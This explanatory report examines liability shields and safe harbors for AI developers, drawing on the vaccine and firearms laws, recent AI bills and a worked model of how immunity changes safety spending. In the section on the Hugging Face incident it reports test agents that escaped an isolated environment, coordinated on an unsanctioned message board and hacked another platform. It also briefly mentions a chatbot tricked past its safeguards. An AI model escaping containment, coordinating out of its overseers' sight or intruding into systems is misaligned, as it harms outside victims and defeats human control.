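# What the vaccine and firearms liability shields teach about safe harbors for AI developers

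## Lawsuits, liability shields and safe harbors

A liability shield is a statute that bars or limits lawsuits against a class of defendants. American legislatures have passed shields for employers, airlines, internet platforms and health workers, among others, usually on the argument that lawsuits would stop an industry from doing something useful. Some shields amount to unconditional immunity, because they protect a company even if it adopts no particular safety practice. Others are safe harbors, which lawyers also call conditional immunity, and protect only companies that meet stated conditions.

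Lawmakers are weighing both liability shields and safe harbors for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Two older federal laws give some idea of what to expect. The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 (the Vaccine Act) moved most claims against vaccine makers into a public compensation fund. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 (PLCAA) barred most suits against gun companies over crimes that other people commit with guns, but created no fund for victims.

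### How a tort claim works

A tort is a wrongful act or omission for which the person harmed can sue, and tort liability is the duty to pay for that harm. Judges developed most tort law case by case. Nearly all of it is state law, so the rules differ somewhat between states. When Congress shields an industry from liability, it overrides those state rules, which lawyers call preempting them.

Suppose a driver reads a text message, runs a red light and breaks a pedestrian's leg. The pedestrian would sue for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), the pedestrian would have to prove that the driver owed them a duty of care, that the driver breached it by looking at the phone, and that the breach caused an injury the law recognizes. To prove causation, the pedestrian must show that the leg would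 not have broken if the driver had not read the message, and that the link between the two is direct enough that the driver could have anticipated such a result. A pedestrian who succeeds can collect compensatory damages for hospital bills, lost wages and pain. In egregious cases, a court may add punitive damages to punish the driver.

Now suppose the driver was watching the road and braked in time, but the brakes failed. The driver did nothing wrong, and the pedestrian doesn't know whether anyone at the car company did. Strict liability is liability for harm regardless of how careful the defendant was, and its best-known form applies to companies that sell defective products. The pedestrian has to show that the car was defective when the company sold it and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anyone at the company was careless.

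The usual definitions of a product defect come from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law reproduced in an NYU Law (2014) course outline. If one car leaves the factory with a cracked brake line, it has a manufacturing defect because it departs from the company's own design, and the company is liable even if it took all possible care. If every car of that model has brakes that overheat on long hills, and a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, the car has a design defect. If the brakes work well only when the owner changes the fluid every two years, and the manual omits this, the warnings are defective. Design claims reach furthest because a bad design is present in every unit on the road. They also bring back something like negligence, since the jury has to decide whether the company should reasonably have built the product differently.

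If the brakes work but the driver steers into a crowd on purpose, the harm comes from third-party misuse, meaning that someone other than the maker used the product unlawfully. This kind of harm matters for both guns and AI. The victims can sue the driver, who may have no money. Whether they can also sue the maker depends largely on whether the maker could have foreseen the misuse, and courts have some freedom in deciding what was foreseeable.

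All of this already applies to AI companies, without any new statute. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) describe three hypothetical cases in which they find it plausible that the developer would be liable for failing to take reasonable care. In the first, researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. In the second, a user tells a released model to make money, and the model hacks into bank accounts. In the third, a company releases a system without checking how people might abuse it, and a criminal uses it to build a worm.

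Strict liability claims are less likely to succeed. Courts have mostly declined to treat software as a product unless it is part of a physical object. They also impose strict liability on a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, but they are reluctant to add others. In May 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues found little if any case law on the makers of general-purpose models. They expected states to diverge on liability for misuse, as states have on gun makers' liability for mass shootings. A shield for AI developers would therefore remove a liability whose size is not well known.

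### What lawsuits do

Defenders of tort law say that lawsuits compensate the injured, deter carelessness, and bring internal documents into the open. The congressional primer also lists punishment as a purpose. A shield can interfere with each of the first three separately, so it helps to consider them one at a time.

The simplest function of a lawsuit is to compensate the victim. If one party wrongfully causes another's broken leg, tort law moves the cost from the victim to the party who caused it. Without a lawsuit or some substitute, the cost stays with the victim, or with the victim's family, insurer or local hospital.

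A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a financial reason to prevent it, and settlements and long litigation add to the pressure. This pressure doesn't always work on AI developers. If a criminal uses AI to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that a model was involved, let alone which one. Judgments can take years. And a company cannot pay out more than it has, so the prospect of a lawsuit gives it no more reason to avoid a catastrophe ten times larger than its assets than one that would just bankrupt it. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude from these limits that tort law should supplement safety regulation but cannot replace it. They also note that liability can discourage useful products. AI benefits people who never pay the developer, and a company that must cover every harm while capturing only part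 of the benefit may hold back products that would have done more good than harm. This risk is greater under strict liability than under negligence.

Lawsuits bring documents out through discovery, the pretrial stage when each side must hand over relevant records and answer questions under oath. In *Removing Torts*, an article on when legislatures should grant immunity, the law professor Betsy Grey treats this exposure as one of the main things a shield takes away. Many shields end a case at the first filing, before discovery starts, so the public gets neither the records nor a verdict.

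Grey's account of the September 11 attacks shows the loss in practice. Eleven days after the attacks, Congress capped the airlines' liability at the limits of their insurance and set up a fund for victims. The fund worked well as compensation, with 97 percent of eligible claimants filing and fewer than ninety people suing instead. But the lawsuits it replaced would also have served as an investigation. Congress and the president later created a commission to investigate, and its report made forty-one recommendations without specifically addressing the airlines' failures.

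Discovery can also give a developer a reason not to write risk assessments, since a jury may one day read them. Van der Merwe and colleagues raise this worry about negligence law in particular. They suggest that legislatures could require companies to investigate and record risks, or could let such records count in a company's favor, neither of which involves immunity.

### Two choices in drafting a shield

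A drafter who has decided to limit lawsuits still has to choose whether to attach a condition and whether to create a fund.

A carmaker that meets every federal brake standard can still lose a lawsuit brought by an injured pedestrian. Courts normally treat compliance with regulations as evidence of reasonable care and leave the jury free to find that a reasonable company would have done more. Under a safe harbor, a company that proves it met the listed conditions wins the case. This gives the company certainty, because it can read the conditions in advance instead of waiting for a jury to judge its conduct. How much the public gains depends largely on whether the conditions require anything companies were not already doing, and whether somebody checks that companies meet them.

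A no-fault fund pays injured people without requiring proof that anyone was careless. The oldest large American example is workers' compensation, which states began adopting in the early 1900s. In exchange for these payments, employees give up the right to sue their employer and to recover damages for pain. Grey points out that this exchange replaces only part of what a lawsuit did. Payments are usually lower, and because no one determines fault, most of the deterrence and public exposure is lost. Industry contributions could restore some deterrence if companies that caused more harm paid more, but a flat tax on all companies would not.

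Most liability shields come without a compensation fund. Grey calls such substitute schemes "the exception rather than the rule", and the thirty states that protected businesses from COVID-19 lawsuits in 2020 and 2021 offered none. Taking away the right to sue without a substitute raises a slight constitutional doubt. When employers challenged workers' compensation in 1917, the Supreme Court suggested in passing that a legislature might have to offer a reasonably just substitute before taking away common-law rights, but it has never settled the point.

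### The vaccine law and the firearms law

President Reagan signed the Vaccine Act in November 1986, after manufacturers facing lawsuits had threatened to leave the market. The act created the Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, a federal no-fault fund where families must seek relief before they can sue (Congressional Research Service, 2011). In court, the U.S. Code's *Standards of responsibility* bar liability for unavoidable side effects if the manufacturer prepared the vaccine properly and gave proper directions and warnings. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court read this as barring every design-defect claim over a vaccine's side effects. A family can still sue over a contaminated batch, but not on the grounds that the company should have made a safer vaccine.

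Before PLCAA became law on October 26, 2005, cities and shooting victims had been suing the gun industry on broad legal theories. In 1998, for example, Chicago sued 22 manufacturers, 12 gun stores and 4 distributors over what gun crime cost its police and hospitals. The U.S. Code's *Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms* (2022) protects manufacturers, importers, dealers and their trade associations from civil suits over the criminal or unlawful misuse of a gun, and it ended the suits then pending. It has six exceptions. The most important, the predicate exception, allows a suit when a company knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns and the violation caused the harm. Members of Congress have introduced bills to repeal some or all of the act in every Congress since the 113th, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2025).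 A discussion draft from Senator Curtis's office, *Stopping Harmful and Outrageous Torts Act* (2026), would instead widen the immunity.

The Vaccine Act comes close to being a safe harbor for claims about warnings, but not for claims about design. If a manufacturer complied with federal drug law, its warnings are presumed proper. The family can overcome that presumption only by showing fraud or the intentional withholding of information, or by presenting clear and convincing evidence that the company was careless despite complying. Compliance also rules out punitive damages, unless the company committed fraud, withheld information or did something else illegal that bears on the vaccine's safety and effectiveness. The bar on design claims has no compliance test of its own. It applies whether or not the manufacturer ever looked for a safer formula, so protection against a poor design has to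 come from the federal regulators who approve each vaccine before sale. Where the act does set a condition, it only requires the company to obey drug laws that already applied to it.

PLCAA requires less. A manufacturer needs a federal license to qualify, and it loses protection in some cases if it breaks the law, but no clause requires it to design a safer gun, screen its dealers or test anything. Congress justified this partly by finding that government already regulated firearms heavily, which is true of sales and possession but not of design. Grey notes that no federal agency has authority over the safe design of firearms, and that Congress expressly forbade the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which oversees most household products, from regulating guns.

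With one older example in each of the remaining boxes, the two choices make a grid:

| | A fund pays the injured | No fund |
|---|---|---|
| **Protection depends on a safety condition** | Vaccine Act (for warnings and punitive damages) | Laws that make regulatory compliance a complete defense |
| **No safety condition** | Workers' compensation | PLCAA; Section 230, the 1996 law that protects internet platforms from suits over what users post |

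The grid's columns concern payment and its rows concern deterrence, so it leaves out exposure. A drafter who wants to keep exposure has to provide for it separately. The Vaccine Act partly does this by requiring manufacturers and health care providers to report listed adverse events to the government, but PLCAA has no similar requirement.

Each law resembles part of the AI problem, but neither is a close match. When a criminal uses a chatbot to build a computer worm, the developer is in roughly the position of a gun maker whose gun is used in a crime. A model that hacks a bank when its user asked only for money is closer to a vaccine with a bad side effect, because the product does the damage in ordinary use. A bill that shields developers from both kinds of claim would be as broad as the two older laws combined.

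Van der Merwe and colleagues think that an unconditional shield like Section 230's would be a mistake for frontier developers, given the risks to security and safety. They are less sure about a conditional one. It might balance innovation against responsible conduct, but it would also weaken a company's reasons to do more than the conditions require, and it could lock in early safety practices while the field is still working out what good practice is. However, given the gaps described above, lawsuits may deter AI developers so little that a shield would barely reduce public safety and a well-chosen condition would improve it.

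## Reading an AI safe-harbor bill: who is protected, from what, and on what condition

Much of what a liability shield does depends on its definitions. Two bills can both offer conditional immunity and yet protect different companies from different lawsuits, in return for very different amounts of work. Five questions bring out most of the differences:

1. Which defendants does the bill protect? It may cover only the companies that train the largest models, or everyone who sells a product with a model inside it.
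2. Which harms does it cover? Drafters can limit a shield by the size of the harm, by the setting in which it happens, or by who causes it.
3. Which fault standard survives? Few shields block every lawsuit. Many still let victims sue if they can prove something worse than ordinary carelessness.
4. What must the developer do in return?
5. What do injured people get instead of a lawsuit?

Fault standards range from easy to hard for a plaintiff to meet. Suppose a criminal uses a model to write a computer worm that shuts down a hospital's systems, and the hospital sues the model's developer. Under strict liability, the hospital has to prove only that the model was defective. Under negligence, it has to prove only that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Under a recklessness standard, it has to prove that the developer knew of a serious danger and released the model anyway. Under an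 intent standard, it has to prove that the developer meant to cause the harm or knew that the harm was practically certain.

Recklessness is much harder for the hospital to prove than negligence, because it must show what the company knew, not just what it should have known. A company that never tested whether its model could write worms may well have been negligent. But the hospital would have difficulty proving that the company ignored a danger it never looked for, although a court might treat deliberate ignorance as reckless. A recklessness standard can therefore favor companies that test less, unless the bill also makes testing a condition of protection.

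### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the RISE Act (U.S. Congress, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, 2025) on June 12, 2025. The bill would protect developers of AI that doctors, lawyers, engineers and other licensed professionals use in serving clients. Suppose a radiologist uses an AI tool to read a scan, the tool misses a tumor, and the patient's cancer spreads. If the developer had met the bill's conditions and had not been reckless, the patient could sue only the radiologist.

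The bill would protect far more than frontier developers. Its definition of a developer includes anyone who trains or modifies an AI product, controls its design, or sells it under their own brand. A small firm that puts its logo on another company's model would be protected if it published the required documents.

The shield covers only "errors", which include false, misleading or incomplete outputs that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm. Foreseeable harm is the usual subject of a negligence claim, so the bill would remove the claims that an injured client is most likely to bring. It would not apply if a patient uploaded a scan to a chatbot at home, because no professional was involved, and it would not block state-law claims of fraud or knowing misrepresentation. The immunity depends on who used the tool, not on who was hurt. If an engineer relies on faulty AI calculations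 for a client's footbridge and it collapses, the developer would apparently be immune from suits by the pedestrians as well as by the client.

In return, the developer must publish two documents before releasing the product. A model card describes the sources of the training data, the developer's tests and their results, and the product's intended uses and limitations. A model specification contains the instructions that shape the model's behavior, including the hidden prompt it receives before a conversation starts, any guiding document the developer used in training, and the guidance for people who rate its answers. The developer may redact trade secrets unrelated to safety but must justify each redaction in writing. It must also give professionals clear documentation of known failures and suitable uses.

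These conditions require only disclosure, though of material that companies can otherwise keep private. The developer need not run any particular test or reach a minimum accuracy, and no agency reviews the documents. The model card has to be as rigorous as those of industry peers, so a thin card is enough if the whole industry publishes thin cards. A developer could truthfully report that its tool misses one tumor in five and still qualify. A stricter bill might have withheld immunity until an outside body certified the product.

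The duty to update is also weaker than it looks. A developer has 30 days to revise its documents after it releases a new version or discovers a new and material failure mode. If it misses the deadline, it loses immunity only for later harm that the missing update caused. Say the developer learns on March 1 that its tool overlooks a certain kind of tumor, and publishes nothing. It is still immune if a patient is harmed on March 20, but it loses immunity toward a patient harmed on April 20 if that patient can show the update would have prevented the harm. And because the 30 days for a failure start only when the developer discovers it, a developer that doesn't look for failures may never have to add them to its documents.

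The bill creates no compensation fund, so an injured person who cannot sue the developer is left mainly with a malpractice claim against the professional. Senator Lummis's office says in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) that this is deliberate, because professionals should check what the AI produces and stand behind their advice. Her office argues that current law exposes developers to legal risk even when trained people use their tools responsibly, and that differences between states discourage investment. But a malpractice claim also requires fault. If the radiologist was as careful as a competent radiologist should be, and the developer was negligent but not reckless, the patient cannot recover from either.

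The Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee on the day Lummis introduced it. Congress had not passed it by December 1, 2025, when it was meant to take effect.

### Illinois SB 3444

While Lummis's bill concerns everyday professional errors, SB 3444, which State Senator Bill Cunningham filed in Illinois on February 4, 2026, concerns catastrophes. The official summary in the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) describes a shield for developers whose frontier models cause "critical harms". Munis (2026) explains in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* that these harms are death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. They include cases in which a model helps someone create or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

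The bill uses a size threshold to limit victims' rights, whereas such thresholds usually determine when a company's duties begin. If a developer's carelessness contributed to fifty deaths, the bill would give the developer no protection. If it contributed to a hundred, the families would have to prove intent or recklessness.

The bill would remove negligence claims that a leading AI company could still pay, since such a company could cover a billion dollars in damages. The argument for treating catastrophes differently is that developers may be unable to pay the very largest claims, so a shield against those claims removes less deterrence.

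Two law professors criticized the fault standard in comments to Munis. Anat Lior of Drexel University said the law typically disregards the defendant's state of mind when an activity is highly dangerous, which is the opposite of requiring proof of recklessness. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with legislators on bills to increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would give so little in return for near-total protection.

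A developer could qualify by publishing a safety and security protocol and a transparency report on its website. The bill sets requirements for what these documents contain, but Munis reports that it has no means of enforcing the safety plan. A developer that published a thorough protocol and then neglected it could apparently still claim immunity, unless the victims could show that the neglect was reckless. A developer could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the European Union's safety and security requirements, or by signing an agreement with a federal agency, if the agreement meets certain conditions. In both of these cases, a government would at least help set the terms.

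The act would not offset the shield with a compensation fund for people injured in a catastrophe. They could still sue anyone who misused the model, but that would help only if there was such a person and that person had money. The whole act, including the shield, would stop applying if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements, so developers could lose their protection in Illinois without gaining any from Congress.

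OpenAI supported the bill. A spokesperson said the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses have the technology. Anthropic opposed it, and its head of state and local government relations called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anthropic backed a rival bill, SB 3261, which would require public safety and child protection plans and an incident-reporting system. SB 3261 would also make developers liable if a model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress.

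SB 3444 went to a panel on AI and social media in February. By the end of March it was still in committee, and the Senate had moved the deadline for action to April 24. A week before that deadline, experts told Munis the bill was unlikely to pass.

### The White House's third-party clause

On March 20, 2026, the White House published a three-page list of recommendations for AI legislation. It proposed that Congress not allow states to "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models" (quoted in Kraus 2026, *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation*). The clause has no condition, no fund and no stated fault standard.

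Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Jenner & Block, wrote in *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that the clause could lead to a significant shield like the one PLCAA gives gun manufacturers or Section 230 gives social media platforms. The comparison with guns fits the harm well, since both shields concern crimes that someone else commits with the product. It is weaker on exceptions, because PLCAA has six, including the predicate exception, and the White House clause has none. Exceptions could still be added, since the framework is, as Cooper and colleagues note, a wish list and not statutory text.

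A drafter turning this sentence into a statute would first have to define "penalize." Read narrowly, it covers fines and other penalties under state AI laws, and a victim could still sue for negligence. Negligence law applies to everyone, so the White House gave this reading some support when it said that states should keep enforcing laws of general applicability against developers. Read broadly, "penalize" also covers awards of damages, and the victim's suit would fail. The carve-out for general laws may not settle the matter, since Kraus points out that "general applicability" is itself ambiguous and may protect fewer state laws than it seems to.

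The line between a third party's conduct and the developer's design is also unclear. Suppose a criminal tricks a chatbot into ignoring its safety training and uses it to steal from a bank. The developer would say that the bank is blaming it for someone else's crime, while the bank would say that the developer built a product with weak safeguards. Both descriptions are accurate, and the outcome may depend on which one the court adopts.

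Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability*, argues that this boundary is especially blurred for generative AI, because the developer's design and the user's input together produce the output. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* is still an easy case because no outside criminal was involved. A teenager took his own life after months of manipulative conversations with a chatbot, and his family claimed that the product was defective. A California law requiring companion chatbots to have crisis-prevention protocols would probably survive as well, since a company either has such a protocol or doesn't. A state law requiring developers to keep monitoring users and adjusting their safeguards would be easier to attack. Tran expects legislatures to respond by writing narrower rules, which could be more precise but could also stop states from addressing new harms.

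Congress had not adopted the clause by the summer. A related bipartisan House draft in June would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

### The Hugging Face incident

The White House wrote its clause with human misuse in mind. Cooper and colleagues observed in March that the framework contained little about AI that acts against or without human authority, and a prominent example of such behavior occurred four months later.

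In July 2026, OpenAI was testing advanced models as agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform widely used by developers to store and share code (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its agents were responsible. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the evaluation group METR later found that more than 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had carried out the attack.

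No criminal had misused the model, and nobody at OpenAI had told it to attack Hugging Face, so a shield limited to third parties' unlawful conduct probably would not have covered OpenAI. But it was also unclear which existing laws applied. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee on September 30 that hacking prosecutions may fail when the government has to prove intent, because legislators wrote that requirement for human offenders. He thought state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices could still support civil cases, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

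### Bessent's refusal and what the laboratories wanted

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a liability shield for AI companies in a CNBC interview on September 21. He said OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face incident, and said of AI companies generally, "These labs need to take responsibility for themselves." *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) also quotes him as saying that the labs had just asked for a shield while warning that their technology might destroy the world.

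The public record only partly supports that description. Pringle recounts that in the preceding days, industry leaders had called for more government involvement. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had urged laboratories to slow down and suggested that the US government would have to help make safety standards legally binding worldwide. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that governments should put guardrails around the technology. In Pringle's account, neither man asked for immunity from lawsuits.

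LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, reports that Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, who chaired the September 30 hearing, attacked AI companies there for a different request, an exemption from antitrust law. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so companies that wanted to slow down together might need such an exemption. It would not affect whether someone injured by a model could sue. Bessent may have confused the exemption with a liability shield, or he may have known of private requests. OpenAI had supported a state bill for a liability shield that spring, but Anthropic had opposed it.

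By October, the administration's stance had changed since March, at least in emphasis. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) described its embrace of legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. According to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), the White House preferred lawsuits to new rules, although experts doubted that existing law covered rogue agents. This approach fits poorly with a broad reading of the March clause, because if Congress stopped states from holding developers liable for misuse, there would be fewer lawsuits to enforce safety.

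### Proposals to widen liability

Bills that expand liability answer the same five questions in reverse: they specify which defendants can be sued more easily, and over what.

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut responded to the agent attacks with the AI Agent Accountability Act. Graham (2026) reported on October 1 in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that they had introduced it, but a day later LaCasse described it as a planned bill. According to both, developers could face criminal as well as civil liability when their agents hack other systems.

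Accounts of the fault standard differ more. According to Roll Call, Hawley said that developers would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. A Chinese-language summary, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), reports a lower threshold for developer liability. Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack. "Should have known" is the language of negligence. For an incident like the one at Hugging Face, the difference could decide the case. A plaintiff might easily show that OpenAI should have known its agents could hack, but would find it much harder to show that the company knowingly ran a serious risk of an escape.

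The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, and would let the US attorney general and state attorneys general bring cases. Ohm suggested that Congress go further by letting injured people sue developers and deployers under that law, and by imposing strict liability for deaths and serious physical injuries connected to an AI cyber incident. Hawley had already worked with Senator Dick Durbin on the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products so people could bring product liability claims, as Hawley's office explained in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*.

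Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts released a draft of the CLAIM Act on October 7. It is separate from her FRONTIER Act, which deals with outside verification of safety practices. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the CLAIM Act would clarify developers' liability for harm done by their agents and make it easier for third parties to sue. In this draft, a "third party" is an outsider whom the AI harms, whereas in the White House framework it is a person who uses a model to break the law. Readers comparing AI bills should check whether the term refers to the victim or the wrongdoer.

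The SAFE AI Act, another congressional discussion draft, uses the term in Trahan's sense. According to the publication Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), it would make developers liable for their models' actions against third parties, even when the developers did not intend those actions.

The most detailed of these proposals is the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill that the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, wrote for state legislatures. It would classify frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, which would settle, for these models, the old dispute over whether software counts as a product. It would also bar the defense that a model acted autonomously or unexpectedly. Kraus notes that California already has a similar rule for civil cases.

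Courts would apply the state's existing tests for a defect and also consider whether people could realistically stop the model in time, whether independent testers had tried to break its safeguards, and whether those safeguards could withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them. A bank robbed with the help of a tricked chatbot could therefore argue that the chatbot's weak safeguards were a defect. This resolves the ambiguity in the White House clause in the victim's favor.

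The developer, the distributor and the company deploying the model would be jointly and severally liable for harm that each helped cause, so the victim could collect the full amount from any one of them and leave that company to recover shares from the others. A developer could not use contracts to pass its liability to customers. It could avoid being treated as the manufacturer if it proved that someone else had substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm. This exception would not cover changes that the developer knew or should have known its release would make possible. A company that publishes a model anyone can download and modify would therefore usually have trouble relying on the exception when a user strips out the safeguards.

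Unlike a safe harbor, the model bill would not let compliance with regulations or industry standards defeat a claim by itself. Many of the practices a safe harbor might require would still count, but only as evidence that the AI model was not defective. Developers would also have to keep records of testing, incidents and model behavior for at least six years. If relevant records were missing, a court could assume that they would have hurt the developer's case. This partly answers the worry that discovery discourages companies from writing down risks, since missing records could count against them too.

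The table compares the proposals on the five questions. If a proposal widens liability, "defendants" means the people it would expose to liability, and there is no shield to qualify for.

| Proposal | Defendants | Harms | Fault standard | Required in return for protection | What the injured get |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | Anyone who builds, modifies or brands an AI product | Errors when licensed professionals use AI for clients | Recklessness or willful misconduct | Published model card and specification, documentation, updates | A malpractice claim against the professional |
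| Illinois SB 3444 | Frontier developers | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Recklessness or intent | Published safety protocol and transparency report, or EU or federal terms | No substitute |
| White House clause | AI developers | Third parties' unlawful conduct | Unspecified | Nothing | No substitute |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Developers and operators of agents | Hacking by agents | Recklessness, or negligence for developers in one account | No shield | Civil liability, with enforcement by attorneys general |
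| CLAIM Act draft | AI developers | Harm that agents do to outsiders | Intended to make suits easier | No shield | An easier route to damages |
| SAFE AI Act draft | AI developers | Models' unintended actions against outsiders | No intent needed | No shield | A claim against the developer |
| Future of Life Institute model bill | Frontier developers, distributors and deployers | Harm from a defective frontier model | A defect under state product law | No shield; safety practices count as evidence | Full damages from any liable company |

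## Calculating how a shield changes what a developer spends on safety

A liability shield reduces what a developer loses when its product hurts someone. To predict the effect on safety, economists ask which level of precaution is cheapest for the firm, counting both the precautions and the accidents it will have to pay for. The law professor Steven Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out the standard version. A firm picks the safety spending, x, that makes this sum as small as possible:

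x + p(x) × L

Here p(x) is the probability of an accident when the firm spends x, and L is what the accident would cost the firm. The probability falls as spending rises, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The firm's expected loss is p(x) times L, so a 5 percent chance of losing $100 million is an expected loss of $5 million.

The firm's loss, L, can differ greatly from the harm to everyone else, which Shavell calls h. Under strict liability the firm pays for all the harm, so the level of safety spending that minimizes the firm's total costs is also best for society. A shield lowers L but does not change h.

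### A worked example

Imagine a developer that is about to release an AI agent. If things go badly, the agent will do $2 billion of damage to strangers, perhaps by shutting down hospital systems. The developer can choose among four safety programs, with these invented costs and effects (dollar amounts in millions):

| Safety spending | Chance of disaster | Expected harm | Spending plus expected harm |
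|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 5% | $100 | $100 |
| $20 | 3% | $60 | $80 |
| $50 | 1% | $20 | $70 |
| $100 | 0.8% | $16 | $116 |

The $50 million program is best for society. Doubling the spending to $100 million would prevent only another $4 million of expected harm.

A disaster would also cost the developer $200 million in lost business, whatever the courts did. If it is strictly liable and can pay in full, it stands to lose $2.2 billion in total. If it spends nothing on safety, it has a 5 percent chance of that loss, which costs it $110 million on average. With the $50 million program, the chance falls to 1 percent, so its average cost is $72 million, including the program. That is its cheapest option, so it chooses the program, which is also best for society.

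Under unconditional immunity, a disaster costs the developer only lost business. Its expected loss is $10 million if it spends nothing on safety, and the $20 million program would reduce that by just $4 million, so it spends nothing. Fear of losing customers could replace liability only if customers reacted very strongly. An immune developer would choose the $20 million program only if a disaster cost it more than $1 billion in business, and the $50 million program only if it cost more than $1.5 billion.

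A compensation fund doesn't change this if every developer pays the same amount into it. A flat levy of $30 million, for example, adds $30 million to the cost of all four options, so spending nothing is still the cheapest. The vaccine excise tax is a levy of this kind.

Under a safe harbor, the developer is immune only if it spends at least the required amount. The table shows its total expected cost under each rule, in millions of dollars:

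| Rule | Spend $0 | Spend $20 | Spend $50 | Spend $100 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability | 110 | 86 | 72 | 117.6 | $50 |
| Unconditional immunity | 10 | 26 | 52 | 101.6 | $0 |
| Immunity with a $30 levy | 40 | 56 | 82 | 131.6 | $0 |
| Safe harbor at $20 | 110 | 26 | 52 | 101.6 | $20 |
| Safe harbor at $50 | 110 | 86 | 52 | 101.6 | $50 |
| Safe harbor at $100 | 110 | 86 | 72 | 101.6 | $50, without immunity |

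If immunity requires the developer to spend $20 million on safety, the developer cuts its safety budget from $50 million to $20 million, and the chance of a disaster triples. A $50 million requirement leaves its spending unchanged and saves it $20 million in expected damages. A $100 million requirement has no effect, because the developer would rather stay liable than spend that much to get immunity.

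The same arithmetic applies if courts use negligence instead of strict liability, because a safe harbor is in effect a negligence rule whose standard the legislature sets in advance. If juries would have demanded the $50 million program, a safe harbor that requires only a $20 million program still lowers the developer's spending to $20 million.

### A developer that cannot pay

A judgment-proof developer, one that couldn't pay a judgment in full, behaves differently because it counts only the assets it could lose. In an example from Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), someone with assets of $30,000 treats a possible $100,000 judgment as a loss of $30,000.

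If the developer in the example could pay only $500 million in damages, a disaster would cost it $700 million, including the $200 million in lost business.

| Rule | Spend $0 | Spend $20 | Spend $50 | Spend $100 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | 35 | 41 | 57 | 105.6 | $0 |
| Safe harbor at $20 | 35 | 26 | 52 | 101.6 | $20 |
| Safe harbor at $50 | 35 | 41 | 52 | 101.6 | $0, without immunity |

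Liability alone no longer makes the developer spend anything on safety. A safe harbor that requires $20 million in safety spending does, because spending that amount protects the developer from every damages claim and also lowers its risk of losing business. The same requirement made the richer developer spend less on safety.

Without the safe harbor, victims face a 5 percent chance of a disaster that leaves $1.5 billion unpaid, for an expected loss of $75 million. With it, the chance falls to 3 percent but the whole $2 billion goes unpaid, for an expected loss of $60 million. Victims are better off on average, but they get nothing from the developer if a disaster happens.

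This developer would not spend $50 million to become immune, because staying liable costs it only $35 million. The result at $20 million would change if the lost business came out of the same $500 million, because the developer could lose no more than $500 million in total. Spending nothing would then cost it $25 million and qualifying for immunity would cost $26 million, so it would stay liable.

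Safe harbors can do more for firms between these extremes. A developer able to pay $900 million would choose the $20 million program under strict liability, at an expected cost of $53 million. Meeting a safe harbor set at $50 million would cost it $52 million, so it would move up to the better program. This matches Shavell's more general finding that negligence keeps some firms careful when strict liability would not, because enough care removes the payment altogether under negligence but only makes it less likely under strict liability.

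Whether a condition strengthens safety therefore depends on what the developer would have done without it. Once a developer qualifies, it has no legal reason to do more than the condition requires, and it has no reason to qualify if meeting the condition costs more than the liability it removes. A single statute may have to cover both rich and poor developers, and in this example no safe harbor gets both to spend $50 million on safety.

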